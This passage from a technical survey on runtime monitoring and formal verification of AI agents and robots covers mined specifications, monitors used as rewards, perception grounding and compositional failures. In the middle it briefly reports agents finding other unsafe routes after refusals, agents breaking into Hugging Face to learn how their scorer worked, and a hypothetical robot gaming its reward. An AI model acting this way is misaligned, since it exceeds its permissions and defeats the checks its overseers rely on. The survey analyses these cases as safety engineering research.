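If the robot uses door 9 without a grant every day, software that learns from its traces will treat this as normal. Cho and colleagues' method, for example, learns an automaton from both failed and successful runs, and every state of the automaton is accepting. They prove that merging never makes the automaton reject a sequence from the training data. A later step removes most transitions that occur only once in the log, so an isolated violation may disappear while a repeated one remains. This is acceptable in a tool for predicting behaviour, but someone who used the automaton as a specification would approve whatever the agent does regularly.

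Lawful traces would not solve the problem for P1, because each state of the automaton records only the latest event. If the robot regularly collected grants for both doors before going through door 7 and then door 9, the automaton would accept the step from door 7 to door 9 even without a grant for door 9.

Selecting only successful runs doesn't remove violations either. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of τ²-bench's retail tasks against five explicit rules about tool use. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 (8%) broke at least one rule. A specification learned from those 265 runs as positive examples would have to allow all 21 runs that broke a rule. Of the successful telecom runs described earlier, 71% broke a rule.

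The risk grows when engineers turn mined patterns into instructions. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) extracts "normative" constraints from the logs of people in each role and uses the results to design agents for those roles. A log can show that developers usually merge code without a second review, but it can't establish that they should skip the review.

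Comparing traces with an independent specification can reveal mistakes that a specification mined from those traces would include as normal behaviour. *Agent Behavior Mining* compared its coffee-shop traces with specifications and found that the order agent had skipped calculating the total. A map built only from the traces would have shown this omission as another possible path. ProbGuard also relies on independent judgment, since it learns from traces how likely an unsafe state is, while experts define what counts as unsafe. Mined specifications are still useful as drafts for people to review, or for detecting when an agent's behaviour changes.

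### A monitor used as a reward

Engineers can also feed a monitor's verdicts back into training, as the reward machine does with P1. The agent then learns whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. If the robot were rewarded only for complying with P1, it could earn the full reward by standing still. Adding a reward for deliveries fixes that, but if one grant covers all later entries, the robot could learn to request access to every door in the hospital at the start of its shift. It would then comply with P1 at every door, but the grants would no longer restrict where it goes.

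The evidence that agents do this with formal monitors is indirect, because none of the studies described here trained an agent on a monitor's verdicts and then checked its behaviour by other means. A learner rewarded for the benchmark's verdict would have earned full marks for each of Huang and colleagues' 21 runs, despite the violations in them. This shows that a reward can miss violations, but not that training would make such runs more common.

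Evidence from blocking is weaker still. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safely completed tasks in Sah and colleagues' study to agents finding other unsafe routes after a refusal, but those agents were not learning from the refusals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face come closer to the concern, because METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how their scorer worked, though they were being tested, not trained against a formal specification.

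Even if the robot finds no loophole, training favours behaviour that passes the monitor, so a later pass is weaker evidence that the robot also behaves well in ways the monitor does not measure. Engineers who train on P1 therefore need a check that was not used in training, such as the number of doors the robot requests but never uses.

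## Why learned and hybrid agents are hard to check against formal safety properties

A check that engineers keep out of training still depends on a correct log. If every hospital door has a sensor, the log of the robot's passages is easy to trust. Without sensors, a neural network usually has to work out from the robot's camera images which door it went through. The formula for P1 stays the same, but one misread door number can change the verdict.

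### When a classifier supplies the propositions

Grounding means deciding from raw data whether an atomic proposition holds. Small grounding errors add up. Suppose the robot passes 50 doors in a shift and the network labels each one correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 labels are correct is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so nearly two shifts in three contain at least one wrong label. The network would need to be right about 99.9% of the time to have a 95% chance of completing a shift without errors. Real errors often cluster, for example when sunlight hits a row of signs. More shifts would then be free of errors, but those with errors would contain several.

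If the network misreads door 9 as door 7, the monitor finds the grant for door 7 and misses the violation. The reverse mistake causes a false alarm, and rewriting the formula can't fix either error.

Engineers also have to train a classifier for each new proposition, such as "the gripper is holding the box". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead lets engineers define propositions with reference images. A pretrained encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes usually get similar embeddings. The proposition holds if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of a reference image. The usual temporal operators then combine these propositions.

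In one example, the rule is that the robot must never grasp a certain object, and the reference images show the object ungrasped. In four consecutive frames, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so that frame violates the rule, and the gripper has indeed grasped the object in it.

The verdict depends on the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues compare two ways of setting it, using recordings with known answers. One maximises the F1 score, which balances precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true cases detected). The other uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a guarantee about a new case:

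1. For each recorded run, find the frames where the proposition really holds and take the largest distance among them.
2. Sort these largest distances. With 99 runs and a permitted error rate of 10%, use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. In a new run of the same kind, all the frames where the proposition holds will then fall within the threshold with a probability of at least 90%.

For a simulated car that had to reach a goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The guarantee covers only recall, so a threshold loose enough to pass every frame would also satisfy it.

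Engineers have to decide separately for each proposition whether to favor recall or precision, according to its role in the formula. For P1, a monitor that misses an entry can miss a violation, so "the robot enters" needs high recall. But if the monitor also reads grants from a light above the door, a falsely detected grant makes a forbidden entry look permitted. "The light is green" therefore needs high precision, and a threshold chosen for recall would make the monitor miss more violations.

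In three simulated tasks for robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues' method had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two earlier methods. It scored 0.961 on picking up and placing objects but only 0.593 on sorting blocks. On recordings of real robots, it scored 0.813, compared with 0.390 for the small, 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images and text. This gap is weak evidence about how larger, newer models would perform. The method got the order of the phases right in four of five real recordings. In the fifth, the phases' embeddings overlapped, and no threshold could have separated them cleanly.

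### Verdicts with a margin of error

A monitor can also report how far its estimate might be off. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) does this for past-time signal temporal logic. A network predicts the robustness of simple statements from recent images, and conformal prediction turns each estimate into a lower bound.

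Suppose the network estimates that the delivery robot has stayed 0.3 metres beyond the required distance from people over the last ten steps. If the calibration recordings show that such estimates may be up to 0.4 metres too high, the lower bound on the true margin is −0.1 metres. The monitor therefore can't certify that the robot kept its distance, although it may well have done so.

Engineers can reuse the calibration for any rule that combines the same simple statements with "and" and "or". These operators only select one of the statements' margins, so if no estimated margin is more than 0.4 too high, the combined margin isn't either.

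Hoxha and colleagues tested two designs on a benchmark with pedestrians at a crossroads. One predicts only the current margins and assembles the history itself, and it gave tighter bounds over short periods. The other predicts the margin for the whole period, and its bounds were up to four times tighter over long periods. Both designs met the guaranteed coverage on real driving data from Waymo, a self-driving car company.

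Hoxha and colleagues distinguish a probabilistic guarantee that holds throughout an episode from a weaker one that holds at a randomly chosen moment. A robot could meet the weaker guarantee at 95% and still make most of its errors in the few seconds when someone steps in front of it.

### Missing events

Sometimes the monitor receives no event to label because a message was lost or a camera failed. Ancona and colleagues extend trace expressions with probabilities to handle this. In their example, ground control sends a Mars rover a message every 30 minutes, so the rover can detect when one is missing. While the rover drives autonomously, the next message has a 0.9 probability of being a routine ping, 0.05 of being an order to go at maximum speed, 0.03 of being an order to stop and 0.02 of being an order to slow down. If the message is missing, the monitor keeps all four possibilities and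 their probabilities.

In another example, a missing message between rovers has two possible explanations, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the second message is also missing, there are four, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.09. If it arrives and fits only the likelier of the first two explanations, the monitor drops the other but leaves the likelier one at 0.7, because the dropped explanation could still be true if the second message broke the protocol.

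The same method can handle disagreement between observers. If three observers report different events for one step, the software can record a gap for that step and keep the steps on which they agree.

Each gap must stand for exactly one event, which suits a rover with a fixed schedule better than a robot whose camera fails for an unknown number of doors. The possibilities also multiply, so ten gaps with two explanations each produce 1,024 combinations. Someone must supply the probabilities, although Ancona and colleagues show how to take them from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that software can learn from data. Their software is a proof of concept that they have not yet tested in a real setting.

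A more serious limit for safety is that the monitor fills gaps only with events that the specification allows. If the log lost the robot's entry through door 9, the monitor would fill the gap with a permitted event instead. The method helps a monitor track its position in a protocol, but it can't recover a violation missing from the log.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Even with a perfect log, a trace with no violations shows only that the robot obeyed P1 on that run. An engineer can read a symbolic plan to find the conditions under which the robot would act differently. A learned navigator doesn't list those conditions, and a slightly different camera image may change its move.

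Many clean runs put a statistical upper bound on the violation rate. If the robot breaks P1 in a share p of its runs, the chance of no violation in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So 300 clean runs rule out a violation rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n. At 20 deliveries a day, the hospital could collect 300 runs in 15 days. A bound of one violation in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 clean runs, or 41 years at the same rate.

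The calculation assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only 70%, the same 300 runs give a bound of about 1.4%. Repeated trips along the same corridor, like the repeated τ²-bench tasks, also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

The bound no longer applies when the agent or its surroundings change. If engineers retrain the navigator, the 300 runs describe a policy that is no longer in use. If the hospital opens a new wing that accounts for a tenth of all trips, the old runs provide no evidence about those trips. In the worst case, the robot breaks P1 on all of them, and the overall bound rises from 1% to 10.9%. Attackers can also change an agent's surroundings deliberately, since they look for inputs that the earlier runs did not cover.

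Conformal guarantees have the same weakness. They require the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. New lighting or repainted doors can break this condition without any visible error in the monitor. Hoxha and colleagues suggest combining their method with versions of conformal prediction that adapt to such changes, but leave this to future work.

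Published results are hard to generalize. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on language-model agents and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

Past runs of an agent can't cover its behaviour after it changes. Costantini's self-checks continue after the change and trigger repairs, which may include replacing a software component. The checks catch some of the problems that new behaviour causes, but only in the aspects that a designer chose to check.

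### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Model checking can cover runs that have not happened yet, but it needs a model of the agent's environment. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses the same description of the environment to verify the agent before deployment and to monitor whether the real environment matches it.

One example is a BDI agent that controls a car's speed. It receives four true-or-false facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. The most cautious model allows all 16 combinations of these facts after every action. With this model, the model checker explored 4,906 states in about half an hour. It proved that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe so again or be braking.

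Ferrando and colleagues then added the assumptions that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions rule out six of the 16 combinations. The proof now needed 1,677 states and took just over eight minutes.

The assumptions can also make a dangerous agent pass verification. The researchers changed the program so that it would never override the driver. The property can be proved for this version under the two assumptions, but it is false under the cautious model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. In a driving simulator, this version could crash when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions. The monitor, generated from the same description as the model, reported an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

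That error means the proof no longer applies, though the car may not crash. Ferrando and colleagues note that a driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption without necessarily causing harm, and they leave open how to identify the dangerous cases. During testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. On the road, the car has to hand over control to a person or a backup system, and the warning may come too late for that.

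The monitor also receives the four facts from software that interprets the car's sensors. If this software wrongly reports that it is safe to accelerate, the assumption appears to hold. Monitoring the model therefore doesn't remove the grounding problem, and Ferrando and colleagues leave noisy beliefs to future work.

### ModelPlex: comparing physics with its model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) applies the same idea to systems that obey differential equations. It starts from a proof that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings is safe. A theorem prover then derives the conditions that the real system must meet for the proof to apply to it, and proves that these conditions are correct.

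Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let m be the tank's capacity, x the water level at the last measurement and ε the longest time between two decisions. The controller chooses a flow f, which is negative when water drains out. The verified model allows

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. After a time t, the new level should be x + f·t.

Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would be too late. ModelPlex uses three monitors instead, illustrated here with a 10-litre tank that contains 9.5 litres and a decision every second:

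| Monitor | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified model allows the chosen action | The controller chooses an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, but the limit is 0.5 |
| Prediction monitor | Whether a bounded error in the model could make the next state unsafe | An inflow of 0.4 is allowed, but if the valve may let in 0.2 more, the level could reach 10.1 |
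| Model monitor | Whether the measured change matches the model | After one second at 0.3, the level should be 9.8, but the sensor reads 9.9 |

If a check fails, the system switches to a verified fallback action, such as closing the inlet. The model monitor needs some tolerance because no model of a real tank is exact.

ModelPlex does not require a verified controller, so the controller could be a neural network. Its monitors check each decision without examining how the network reached it. The guarantee holds only if the real system deviates from the model by no more than a known bound, and Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the deviation is unlimited. The basic method also needs measurements of the relevant quantities, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends it to systems that sensors can observe only in part.

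A bound is easier to find for a water valve than for hospital visitors. The delivery robot needed 2.2 metres of clear floor to stop in front of a stationary obstacle. If people may walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second, they can cover about 3.2 metres while it reacts and brakes, so it needs about 5.4 metres. A robot that always kept this distance might never get down a busy corridor. Assuming a lower walking speed would let it through, but the guarantee would no longer cover people who walk faster than that.

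### Requirements that compare several runs

P1 divides individual traces into allowed and forbidden ones. Some requirements can't take this form because they concern how traces relate to each other. Suppose the robot's route must not reveal a patient's diagnosis. On one run, it takes the back corridor to bring medicine to a patient with an infectious disease. On another, it takes the main corridor to a patient with a broken leg in the same ward. Neither route is forbidden, but a visitor who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from the route.

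Non-interference requires that if two runs differ only in secret information, an outside observer sees the same events in both. It is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a whole set of traces. Another hyperproperty is the requirement that a loan agent give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in sex. Logics such as HyperLTL express hyperproperties by referring to several traces in one formula.

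Two traces are enough to show a violation of non-interference, so a monitor can compare each new trace with earlier ones. However, 1,000 runs make 499,500 pairs, and few of these will match in everything except the secret. Rerunning the robot in a simulator with only the diagnosis changed is a more direct test.

The comparison is harder when agents make random choices. A language model may give two different answers to identical inputs, so one differing pair doesn't prove that the secret had any influence. Engineers have to repeat each case many times and compare how often each answer occurs, which gives a statistical result instead of a definite verdict.

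A stricter requirement that a single trace can violate is often easier to enforce. If the navigator never receives the diagnosis, it can't use it to choose a route, and a monitor can check every message to the navigator for that field. This works only if nothing else reveals the diagnosis. For example, a delivery to the infectious diseases ward would reveal it whatever route the robot took.

### Harm that no pattern of events captures

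Other reasonable requirements concern meaning, and no list of tool calls or movements defines them. Examples are "the robot must not frighten patients" and "the agent must not mislead customers." Much of the harm in R-Judge also could not be defined by such a list.

Engineers can replace a property that is hard to formalize with a measurable substitute, such as a speed limit near people. A monitor can check the speed limit exactly, but a robot could obey it and still follow a patient into the bathroom. Alternatively, a language model can judge whether each message is misleading and pass its answer to the monitor as a proposition. The monitor can then easily check the sequence of judgements against the temporal logic formula "the agent never sends a misleading message", but its verdict is only as accurate as the judgements.

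People also disagree about such cases. If two nurses differ on whether the robot frightened a patient, there is no agreed answer to measure the classifier against.

### What can be specified about a neural network

A specification can refer to a BDI agent's internal state because the agent's beliefs and goals have names. For example, an engineer can require that a robot never adopt the goal of entering a ward it believes is closed.

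A neural network's internal state consists of numbers without agreed meanings. An engineer can write a formula about them, such as "unit 212 stays below 0.7", but usually can't say what enforcing it would prevent. Requirements on inputs and outputs are more useful. For example, the navigator's speed command must never exceed 2 metres per second and must be zero when the distance sensor reports an obstacle within half a metre.

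Input and output requirements can also be hard to state formally. For example, "If there is a person in the image, slow down" requires a formal definition of which arrays of pixels contain a person, and nobody has one. Engineers can test the network on labelled images, but this provides only statistical evidence about images like those in the test.

With Kapoor and colleagues' reference images, a formula can refer to a network's internal representation. The formula then depends on the encoder's measure of similarity, which may not match what the engineer had in mind. If all the reference images of a grasped object show the same table, the distance may partly measure whether the table is in view. Kapoor and colleagues concede that people can't fully interpret these propositions. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it is only a self-report.

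### When every component meets its specification and the robot fails

The delivery robot combines a symbolic plan with a learned navigator. Suppose engineers gave each its own specification and checked both against the original trace:

| Part | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Request a door and wait for the grant before sending the robot through it | Met: the plan requested door 7 and waited |
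| Navigator | Reach the destination without a collision, moving only between adjacent areas | Met: the robot reached ward 3 |
| Whole robot | P1: enter no door before the controller has granted access to it | Violated at door 9 |

Neither component malfunctioned. The plan's designers assumed the navigator would use only the doors the plan requested, but the navigator's specification did not require this. For two specifications to guarantee P1, each component must guarantee what the other assumes, and the guarantees together must imply P1. If both specifications are formal, software can check both conditions before the robot moves. In this case, it would have found the missing guarantee.

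The engineers could add it by having the plan send the navigator a list of granted doors and masking all the others. The interface can still fail in other ways:

- **Timing.** Suppose the controller withdraws a grant and the plan updates the list one second later. At 2 metres per second, the robot may already be through the door.
- **Names.** The plan refers to "door7", while the navigator knows only a link between areas 12 and 13. If builders move a wall and someone updates only one of the two maps, the mask may block the wrong door.
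- **Feedback.** A bed stands next to door 7. The navigator backs away from it, as its specification requires, and the plan sends the robot to door 7 again, as its own specification requires. The robot goes back and forth until it misses the deadline in P3.

A learned component also rarely comes with an absolute guarantee. If tests show that the navigator respects the list on 99% of trips, a proof that assumes it always does is invalid. The chance that it respects the list on all of 50 independent trips is about 61%. A mask applied by ordinary code avoids this problem.

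To find the cause of a failure like this, engineers need a log that connects the components. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes one for robots with learned perception that links each action to the alternatives considered, the beliefs behind the choice and the sensor readings behind those beliefs. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped because it detected a worker 1.5 metres away, and the log recorded that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

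Temel tested the design over 500 simulated decisions, with camera data missing in 12% of cases and laser data in 2%. The log linked 98.6% of the factors in these decisions to sensor evidence. Temel also reports that 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed, but elsewhere counts 23 incomplete records, which would put the figure at 95.4%. The figures for competing methods are estimates, not test results.

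These percentages measure how complete the log is, not whether it is correct. If the perception network mistook a worker for a shelf, the log could contain a full chain of evidence for the wrong belief. Investigators could trace the accident to the perception network if they had another record that showed the worker, such as raw video.
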